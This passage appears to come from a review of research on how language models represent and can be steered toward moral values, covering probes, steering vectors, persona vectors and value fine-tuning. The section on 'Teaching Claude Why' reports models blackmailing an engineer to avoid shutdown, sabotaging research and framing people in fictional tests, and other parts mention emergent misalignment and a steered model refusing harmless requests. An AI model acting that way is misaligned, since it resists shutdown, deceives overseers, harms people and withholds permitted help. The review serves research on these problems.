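Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations form two clusters. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. If networks had learned this structure, the directions for foundations in the same cluster should be closer to each other than to those in the other cluster.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether six moral foundations split into two predicted groups of three. There are only ten ways to split six foundations like this, so the predicted split would rank first by luck one time in ten, and the test could not have reached the usual 5% standard of significance. In OLMo-2 1B, the predicted split did not rank above fourth at any layer.

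Yu and colleagues examined the question in more models, using 14 from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These form seven pairs, each with one version from before fine-tuning and one from after. For each of five foundations (they left out liberty), they collected about 200 scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines in a play. Psychologists wrote some of the scenarios and GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. The team computed each foundation's vector by comparing its scenarios with breaches of social convention.

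Yu and colleagues tested these vectors on Reddit posts. In every model, the vectors separated posts about a moral foundation from non-moral posts, but not by much. In the models before fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups was 0.16 to 0.71 times the spread within them. In the typical model, a post about authority scored higher than a non-moral post 61 percent of the time, and a post about loyalty 56 percent, where chance is 50 percent. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from the best layer for each model and foundation, chosen on the same posts. Yu and colleagues describe the match with human judgements as strong, which seems too generous.

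The signal was present before fine-tuning, so pretraining must have produced it. Fine-tuning then changed it differently across model families, strengthening the signal for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakening it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning also made the Llama vectors more consistent. Averaged over foundations, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones in a third of the 8B model's layers before fine-tuning and in only 4 percent afterwards.

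To compare two foundations, Yu and colleagues measured how well the direction from one to the other separated posts about each. Neither study found the predicted groups:

| Pair | Prediction | Reblitz-Richardson (OLMo-2 1B) | Yu and colleagues (14 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Close | Among the closest pairs in later layers | Nearly merged in all 14 |
| Fairness and care | Closer than fairness and authority | Further apart than fairness and authority | Further apart than fairness and authority in 12 |
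| Care and sanctity | Far apart | In the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers | Sanctity far from all the others in 12 |

The apparent disagreement in the last row may come from the clustering procedure. At the first, eighth and last layers, the cosine between care and sanctity was below the average for all pairs, so the procedure may have grouped them because both lay some way from the rest. Yu and colleagues also describe care and sanctity as standing apart, with fairness, loyalty and authority bunched between them.

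The agreement on fairness and authority is more interesting, since the two studies used different models, texts and measures. It may arise because people write about both in similar settings, such as courts, schools and workplaces. Yu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards compliance may also bring these foundations together. They don't treat the result as a test of whether the theory describes human psychology, and they note that the two groups of foundations don't appear consistently in surveys across cultures either.

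The researchers treat their result as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible parts, over the view that all moral judgement is about harm. Care and sanctity have distinct positions in these models, which fits pluralism. But loyalty and authority are so close together that five separate dimensions is probably too many.

### Smaller parts, and pushing on the directions

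A foundation's vector may combine many smaller features. Yu and colleagues looked for these in four of the models, using sparse autoencoders. They picked the ten features closest to each foundation's vector, collected the web texts that activated each feature most, and asked GPT-5.1 what the texts had in common. Human experts checked the features that GPT-5.1 linked to a foundation and corrected about 8 percent of the descriptions.

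Care split into several features, including ones for physical suffering, emotional distress, child development and health advice. Authority split into features for governments, regulations and official roles. Many of these are topics rather than moral evaluations. One feature labeled as authority responds to words like "assistant" in "assistant professor", and one labeled as care responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. No feature received a confident label of loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the small sample of texts.

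They then steered the models by adding a foundation's vector to the activation while a model rated items from a questionnaire about moral concerns on a scale from 1 to 5. The added vector was at most 20 percent of the activation's usual length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with the size of the added vector, and fell when they subtracted the vector instead. But they picked the layer with the steepest response from those that passed their test for linearity, so the figure means that at least one layer responded this way in each of those combinations. The effects were also modest. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope implies a shift of about 0.28 points with the largest vector.

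Adding the ten sparse features together worked at least as well as adding the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. This suggests a few features account for much of the vector's effect on the answers. Steering did little damage to general knowledge, lowering scores on a standard test covering 57 subjects by at most 2.25 percentage points with the vectors and 3.45 with the features.

The main steering results cover only the matching foundation, for example the care score after a push along the care vector, so they don't show whether the push affected the other foundations. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues pushed the models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire from a different theory of values. If the foundations had collapsed into one, the difference between care and authority would be mostly noise and should have no consistent effect. Instead, concern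 for others tended to rise, and attachment to tradition and conformity tended to fall. Across six such measures and 14 models, 76 percent of the changes matched the predictions. This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because two of the six measures are summaries that include others. Results also varied widely between models, and self-described political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14.

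Reblitz-Richardson reports a preliminary check that supports the same conclusion. Removing a moral foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B disrupted the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of text about other foundations. The check did not include random directions for comparison.

### Moral good and other kinds of good

People call actions, sentences and watches good in different senses. If a network used a single direction for all of them, a probe for moral goodness would partly measure grammar and price, and steering towards moral goodness would have odd side effects.

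Cho and colleagues showed that some models rate grammatical sentences about wrongdoing as ungrammatical, and they found a stronger effect for price. They took 17 acts, from very bad to very good, and added an irrelevant object to each at four price levels. For example, a nurse wears a cheap watch in one sentence about a kidney donation and an expensive watch in another. The morality of the act barely correlated with the price of the object (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.24 with the real prices.

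The confusion ran mostly one way. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and hardly responded to grammar or price. To test for a causal link, Cho and colleagues reversed the model's activations along the moral direction while it rated economic value. Removing the moral component had not worked reliably. With the reversal, the ratings' correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral content had been interfering with the model's judgement of price.

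Some of this may be a weakness of smaller or older models. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested didn't mix up morality and grammar, though GPT-5.4 nano's economic ratings still correlated with morality at 0.46. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and economic directions correlated positively in an early layer but strongly negatively (−0.80) in the middle layers, so the two kinds of value don't simply share one direction. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap begins in pretraining, because people use the word "good" for all these things, and that fine-tuning reinforces it.

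Liga and colleagues found a shared mechanism for verdicts as well. Besides the general-purpose attention heads, they found a single direction that moved moral judgements, judgements by other norms and judgements of ordinary good and bad fortune in all 14 of their models. The heads also mattered on scenarios the researchers hadn't written. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

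Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that one direction represents both what is good and what is true. They gave a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported them. The direction along which its activations varied most accounted for 26 percent of the variation and predicted its answers well. Shifting the activations along this direction also changed how the model classified the mood of news headlines and whether it accepted simple facts. When the shift made the model answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it gave the false reason that "i" comes before "h".

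The direction might represent agreement, in the sense of an upcoming "yes", rather than goodness. Lu and colleagues allow for this by naming it the valence-assent axis. They also found that, for true and false statements about the order of letters, positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction for truth. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because if the activations for true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give highly correlated positions, even if the angle between the directions is large. The steering results are better evidence that judgements of value and of fact share some machinery.

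The evidence for many directions mostly concerns which moral subject a text is about, and there are several such subjects. The foundation probes separate moral from neutral text and were trained on sentences about both kind and cruel acts, while Yu and colleagues' vectors separate one kind of offence from another. The evidence for one direction comes from Liga and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, who found directions related to whether a verdict is positive or negative. One direction accounts for much of that difference, though it isn't specific to morality.

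Models can also represent a verdict separately from the reason for it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used examples that varied independently in their verdict and in whether the reasoning appealed to a rule or to consequences. In each of three models, it found one direction for the verdict and an orthogonal direction for the style of reasoning. Any model that represents both properties would be expected to have separate directions for them, because the examples were built to make them unrelated. Still, the result rules out the possibility that these models represent "wrong" and "against the rules" as the same thing.

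### What it takes to weigh several values

A handful of directions is cheap to specify. For a reader who already has OLMo-2 1B, six probes take up about 25 kilobytes. If moral judgement only required adding up the six readings with fixed weights, it would be cheaper still, because the sum is itself a single direction. Write v1 to v6 for the foundation directions, h for the activation and w1 to w6 for the weights:

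w1(v1 · h) + … + w6(v6 · h) = (w1v1 + … + w6v6) · h

The expression in brackets on the right is one fixed vector. So using several moral directions instead of one can change the verdict only if their weights vary from case to case, or if their readings combine in some way other than addition.

Ordinary moral judgement seems to need weights that vary from case to case. Suppose that covering for a friend who was late to work scores 2 for loyalty and −1 for fairness, and that covering for a friend who robbed a customer scores 4 and −2. With fixed weights, the second total is twice the first, so the two totals have the same sign. Someone who accepts the first act and rejects the second must be weighing loyalty against fairness differently in the two cases, as moral particularists would expect.

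The function that sets the weights could be small or very large. Six fixed weights at 16 bits each take 96 bits, and by the formula in the first section, about 1,400 labelled cases would be enough to get the error below 5 percent. If the weights differed across 20 types of situation, they would take 1,920 bits and about 26,700 cases, assuming the learner can already tell which type of situation it is in. If the weights depended on finer details, the number of cases needed would have no obvious limit.

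Of these studies, Reblitz-Richardson's work on dilemmas comes closest to addressing the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes distinguished each type of dilemma from neutral sentences with 94.2 percent accuracy on average, but each type had only about four test pairs, and the figure uses the best of 16 layers.

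Reblitz-Richardson then found that, at the best layer, the directions for a dilemma's two foundations made up about 12 percent of the squared length of the dilemma's own direction. Pairs of foundations not involved in the dilemma made up 4.4 percent, and random directions 0.1 percent. The dilemma's two foundations usually contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between them rather than a settled verdict.

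That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The probes were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, not to predict how the model would resolve them. A probe that only detected both subjects would show equal contributions whatever the model decided. The remaining 88 percent also need not represent conflict. Some of it may reflect format, since the dilemmas are short stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that the dilemma and foundation directions no longer formed separate clusters when only their moral components were compared. Each dilemma direction also comes from just 16 training pairs, so some of the remainder must be noise.

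Yu and colleagues' questionnaires don't test weighing either, because they measure how much a model endorses each concern, not which concern should win. Liga and colleagues did find one regularity, that models' answers often treated harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself. Researchers could study the weighing function directly by labelling dilemmas with people's verdicts and applying Voita and Titov's codes to those labels. A short code would show that the weighing is simple given the network, though a long code would be less conclusive.

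## Does pushing on a moral direction change what a model does?

A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by shifting its activations along a direction while it runs, then check whether its answers change. Steering does change moral choices and character traits in many models, but the effects vary a lot between inputs, and a direction often controls something broader than its name suggests.

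### Adding a vector to the activations

To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to its activation at one layer, and the layers above work with the result:

h' = h + a v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and a is the strength. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the activation (2, 0, 1) extends 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). With a strength of 3, the new activation is (3.8, 0, 3.4), which extends 5 units. This increase follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment tests how the later layers respond to it.

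Researchers usually compute the vector from contrasting examples by subtracting one average from the other, just as they do to find a direction for reading. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that showed a trait and once with the answer that didn't, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letter. Researchers can also contrast two instructions, such as one to apply a particular ethical theory and one that only asks for a decision.

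Researchers often express the strength of a push as a share of the activation's usual length. If the vector is at a right angle to the activation, a push of 10 percent turns the activation by about 6 degrees, and one of 40 percent turns it by about 22. Researchers try several strengths because a weak push may have no effect and a strong one can make the text incoherent.

The layer matters because different layers seem to represent different levels of abstraction. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that about the same one worked best for most traits (layer 13 in a Llama 2 model and layer 21 in a larger Qwen model).

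### Steering moral choices

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) steered moral decisions in eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt described something good, neutral or bad that a character had done, and then an unrelated decision. In one, the character has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for good and neutral histories. They used 180 pairs of histories and decisions to compute the vector, 60 to choose the layer, and 120 to test it.

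They then added the vector to prompts with neutral histories, scaled to 10 percent of the activations' typical length. This raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting the vector lowered it by up to 16.4 points. They tested both adding and subtracting in eight models, and the change was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 cases. In seven of the eight models, adding the vector had a larger effect than describing a good deed in the prompt.

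A small change in probability can hide a large change inside the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the vector multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points. This can happen when a model is already nearly certain. If the probability starts at 99.9 percent, multiplying the odds by 12 raises it to only 99.99 percent.

La Cava and Tagarelli also tested whether any pleasant content would have the same effect. They computed a second vector from favorable histories that had nothing to do with morality, and the moral vector had a larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is better evidence than most probing studies offer that a moral direction tracks more than pleasantness. The comparison favors the moral vector somewhat, because they applied both vectors at the layer they had chosen for the moral one.

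Still, the vector represents whether a character has behaved well, which isn't the same as whether an act is right. It may work by making the model predict what a decent person would do. Yu and colleagues' vectors are similarly ambiguous. They shifted models' ratings of moral concerns, but a model can rate care as important without becoming more caring.

### Two rival theories, nearly one vector

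A steering vector is named after the examples used to produce it, but those examples can differ in several ways, so the name can mislead. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xu and Sun built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They derived each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply the theory and a neutral instruction.

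A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Xu and Sun define a method's selectivity as

selectivity = change in the intended theory's score − change in the rival's score

An instruction that raises the Kantian score by 0.5 and lowers the utilitarian score by 0.4 has a selectivity of 0.9, while a vector that raises both by 0.1 has a selectivity of zero. Instructions in the prompt had a selectivity between about 0.75 and 1. The vectors' average selectivity was close to zero, because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in much the same way. At the lower of two strengths, the two vectors produced the same answer word for word in a fifth to more than half of cases.

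The vectors' geometry explains this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

v(Kantian) = s + d
v(utilitarian) = s − d

The specific part made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, so the vectors were about 26 to 33 degrees apart. The shared part closely resembled the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. In effect, both vectors mostly represented reasoning from some ethical framework and contained little information about which one.

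Xu and Sun also steered with the specific part alone. At its natural size, it was about a tenth as selective as an instruction, and no more selective than a random push the size of the framework vectors. Larger pushes were between a quarter and four tenths as selective as an instruction before the answers got worse. The method can separate some rival targets, though, since vectors built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved answers in opposite directions.

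The study used only 32 test situations, and its two scoring models agreed weakly about how Kantian an answer was. But the identical answers from different vectors show, without any scoring, that the vectors were often interchangeable. A researcher who had compared the Kantian vector only with random ones might have concluded that it controlled Kantian reasoning.

### Steering character

Steering can also target a character trait rather than a moral theory. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in research at Anthropic in 2025. To make one, researchers start from a description of a trait, instruct a model to show it in some responses and not in others, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses definitions for traits such as evil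 ("actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans"), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). Fine-tuning can also shift a model's character along these directions, often in ways the developers didn't expect.

A persona vector may capture only one version of a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil texts into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare. A model steered away from the more common kinds might therefore still do harm in the name of an ideal.

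Changing a trait also doesn't require a vector built for it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. In a Gemma model, the best of these worked 68 percent as well as a vector built for sycophancy, and in a Qwen model, 98 percent as well. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector, although they could still act through the same mechanism later in the model.

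### How reliable is steering?

A vector can have the intended effect on average and still have the opposite effect on many inputs. For example, if it moves 55 percent of inputs by 2 points in the intended direction and 45 percent by 1 point in the opposite direction, the average is 0.65 points in the intended direction. Tan and colleagues found cases like this when they tested two models on 40 datasets about traits and behavior. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Sometimes the effect depended on whether the intended answer was option A or option B, even though the examples used to build the vector were balanced between the two.

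Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 such datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. Reliable steering is therefore some evidence that a behavior has a simple geometry. But Braun also found that wording the examples differently produced different vectors that worked about equally well, so even a reliable vector need not be the model's only direction for the behavior. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a later paper, notes that steering still varies substantially with the concept, the prompt, the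 dataset and the layer.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with its alternatives on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. They measured how well each method detected a concept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also had a language model give each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

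| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference between averages detected concepts as well as any method but steered poorly. So a direction that separates examples well may not be one that later layers respond to. La Cava and Tagarelli similarly found that the best layer for steering differed from the best layer for reading in seven of the eight models. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger pushes always made models worse at following instructions.

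Some of the poor results came from bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled sparse autoencoder features by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in online forums. With a steering strength chosen for each feature, features labelled from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which left out concepts that no feature matched well. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

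La Cava and Tagarelli's finding that steering usually beat the prompt doesn't contradict this, because their prompts described a character's good deed but didn't tell the model to act morally. An explicit instruction would be a fairer comparison, and in Xu and Sun's study, instructions did far better than vectors.

### A moral concept or an assistant's habits?

Pushing on a model may improve its behavior through a concept of right and wrong, or through something else that usually accompanies good conduct. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, suggests that the habits of an assistant play a large part. The study started from the finding that a model fine-tuned to give bad advice on one narrow topic can become malicious on unrelated topics.

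OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with two million features to see what had changed inside such models. It took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and added each one back separately, at 40 percent of the activations' typical length. These ten did most to restore good conduct:

| Kind of feature | Number | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 1 | Instructions and consumer information |
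| Sad news | 1 | Notices of grief and deep remorse |
| Answers | 2 | The answer in question-and-answer text |
| Advice | 4 | Directives, planning, lifestyle, support from peers |
| Official language | 2 | Quotes in announcements, legal and financial documents |

The feature for explanatory content worked best. It reduced both malicious and incoherent answers to below 1 percent in all the affected models, whereas the other features made answers less coherent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature because it was the most active of all the features on the marker that opens an assistant's message.

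None of the ten features represents a general concept of right or wrong. The one for grief and remorse comes closest, though the words most strongly tied to one of the advice features include "dignity" and "ethical". Subtracting the ten features also did little to make the original model misbehave. If one of them were the model's only source of moral judgement, removing it should have had a larger effect. OpenAI suggests that the ten features protect against bad conduct, while other features drive it.

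Moral concepts may still matter to good conduct despite these results. The explanatory feature might switch the model into the role of an assistant, and that role might include moral judgement carried out elsewhere in the network. Strengthening the feature in cases where clear, practical advice would be wrong could test this. If the model gave the advice anyway, its good conduct would depend on its manner of speaking rather than on moral judgement.

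In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the idea of a role. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The direction along which these averages varied most ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the default assistant. When they repeated this with character traits, the assistant's end included "conscientious" and "calm", and the other end included "flippant" and "bitter". Pushing a model towards the assistant's end made it more helpful and less harmful.

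Gemma 2 had nearly the same directions before fine-tuning as after. Before fine-tuning, the assistant direction mainly promoted helpful human roles such as coaches, so pretraining had apparently taught the model a type of person who is both useful and decent. Moving the model towards that type is a simple way to improve its conduct, but it adds competence, calmness and a professional tone along with morality.

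Refusal is a clearer case of a direction that produces a behaviour without a judgement about harm. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) computed a refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and added it at every position in the text. The steered model refused everything, including the harmless instructions. This fits the earlier finding that models represent refusal and harmfulness separately.

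The steered model was still useful as a teacher. Li and colleagues trained an unsteered copy, the student, on 100 harmful instructions. The training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for 50 words and word pieces typical of refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent, while average scores on general tasks hardly changed. In Llama 3 8B, the share fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. The student could still do ordinary tasks, so it had not learned to refuse everything as the teacher did. The refusals came from the steering vector, but the student's existing concepts and its harmful training examples must have determined when it refused.

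### Why a working vector doesn't prove simplicity

A small vector can trigger a large mechanism. Suppose that adding a 4-kilobyte vector makes a model answer in French. French grammar and vocabulary take far more than 4 kilobytes to describe, so the vector only selects an ability that the rest of the network carries out. Similarly, a vector that makes a model more honest shows that honesty has low conditional complexity, meaning that it is easy to select given the network. This is only weak evidence about how much of the network honest behavior requires.

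The failure of a vector doesn't prove that a concept is complex either. The instruction to reason like a Kantian is only a few sentences long, which is a short description for a model that can follow it. Xu and Sun copied the activations at every layer from the last position of a prompt with this instruction into a prompt without it. This reproduced the prediction for the next word, but the full answers showed at most a tenth of the instruction's selectivity. The model seems to keep using the instruction as it writes, so a concept can have a short description without fitting into a single vector.

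Another problem is that strong pushes can produce activations that never occur when the model reads ordinary text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie close to a curved surface within a much larger space, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves activations away from that surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found evidence for this using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Pushing activations in a straight line took them out of the normal region, while pushing them along the curve changed the answers in an orderly way. If a model arranged the seven days around a circle, the point halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday would match no day, because it would be only 22 percent of the way from the center to the edge.

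Moral steering can cause the same problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), stronger uniform pushes towards honesty and compassion made answers from Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, less coherent. Abnormal activations can also change a moral score even when the push doesn't represent a moral concept. In Xu and Sun's experiments, random pushes lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, so they appeared to steer the model slightly towards Kantianism. Steering studies therefore need to compare their vectors with random vectors of the same size and with vectors for rival concepts.

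Even a gentle push shows only that a model can respond to a direction, not that the model normally relies on it. In OLMo-2 7B, La Cava and Tagarelli's vector ranked good histories above neutral ones 68 percent of the time, so the activations contained information about the difference. Reading about a good deed raised the probability of a moral choice by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance, but adding or subtracting the vector changed the odds significantly.

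## How few examples does it take to teach a value?

Steering changes a model only while someone keeps adding the vector. Developers who want a lasting change fine-tune the model on examples, and the number of examples needed is another measure of how simple a value is for the network. That number has been small in recent studies, perhaps a thousand conversations, twenty refusals, or even a single example. But a thousand examples can also make an ordinary language model strong at competition mathematics. A small number may therefore reflect how much the model already learned in pretraining, for values and skills alike.

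### Correct actions and the reasons for them

In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models from several companies sometimes behaved very unethically in fictional tests, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later trained this behavior out of its model Claude. In the paper's three main tests, Claude works as an agent with a goal and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases on average.

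As a first remedy, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved correctly, totaling 30 million tokens (words and pieces of words). Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

They then changed how Claude explained its choices. They added an instruction to Claude's prompt while it generated the transcripts, then deleted the instruction before training. The best instruction, 77 words long, told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. Claude's actions in these transcripts were no more correct than before, but it now gave ethical reasons for them. In one transcript, it reasoned that changing performance data would falsify records, and decided to raise its objection through proper channels. Training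 on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

The most efficient data looked quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

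| Data added in training | Tokens | Unethical actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice matched the largest set of scenarios but used one twenty-eighth as much text. If each advice conversation was about 3,000 tokens long, like the scenario transcripts, there were about a thousand of them.

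Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas, revised them, and answered them while instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Finally, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this last step, the rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. Skipping the revision of the dilemmas made no clear difference.

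Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit this, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. A stricter test would compare answers of equal quality with and without reasons. The training may also have taught Claude to deliberate, which could make it behave better without giving it a new value. In a sample from one of the tests, the model trained on advice lists five options, including blackmail, and weighs the ethics of each before choosing to comply with its shutdown.

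Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses that improved it, so it was already capable of the ethical reasoning. The 77-word instruction is about 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, and accounts for most of the difference between the dataset that led to 15 percent and the one that led to 3 percent. So a short description was enough to specify this kind of conduct to the network, and fine-tuning made Claude adopt it without the instruction.

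Claude Sonnet 4 had also already had safety training. Kutasov and colleagues think it misbehaved as an agent because that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it drew instead on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, the advice extended good conduct that Claude had already learned to a new setting, and a thousand conversations might not be nearly enough to teach that conduct from the start.

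In another experiment, they started with a model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This took much more text than the advice did (one mixture included about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens) and left more of the behavior in place. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the result is what one would expect if the advice needed so little text because of the earlier safety training.

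### The same examples can teach different values

A set of examples may fit several values equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with preferences about cheese. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One spec attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable things, and the other attributed it to valuing American things. They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on texts discussing the first spec and another copy on texts discussing the second. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

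Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

The cheese chats are consistent with a love of affordable things, a love of American things, or a taste in cheese with no wider value behind it. More chats of the same kind couldn't have settled which one the model learned, so this is a small, controlled case of the problem Soares described. The documents determined which one it learned by making that one easier to learn than the others. In terms of description length, they shortened that value's description given the network.

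Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models and got mixed results. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the examples taught, or whether the documents simply instilled the value by themselves. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the joint effect is

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

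For example, if the four scores are 70, 45, 50 and 40 percent, the joint effect is 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 points. Of the twelve joint effects, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect appeared for American things but not for affordable ones. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

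Their main experiment used an invented world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. When the two later favored different crews, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the more profitable crew 92 percent of the time.

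The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter for profit. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked. Replacing 164 examples with ones that favored the charter lowered the other model's rate of profitable choices from 92 to 46 percent.

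Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is fragile. But the other 98 percent of the examples carried no information about which motive was right, so every informative example contradicted the documents. A sensible learner should change its conclusion given that evidence. Suppose that after training on the documents, a model assigns the charter a probability a million times higher than profit, a lead of about 20 bits, and assigns a one in ten chance to a dispatcher departing from their rule. Each example of a profitable choice against the charter is then nine times likelier if profit is the rule, so it removes log2(9), or about 3.2 bits, of the lead, and seven such examples erase it.

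A few clear examples can therefore settle the choice between two values that a network already represents. This helps developers who can supply examples where the intended value conflicts with the alternatives, but a few mistakes in the training data could also do a lot of harm.

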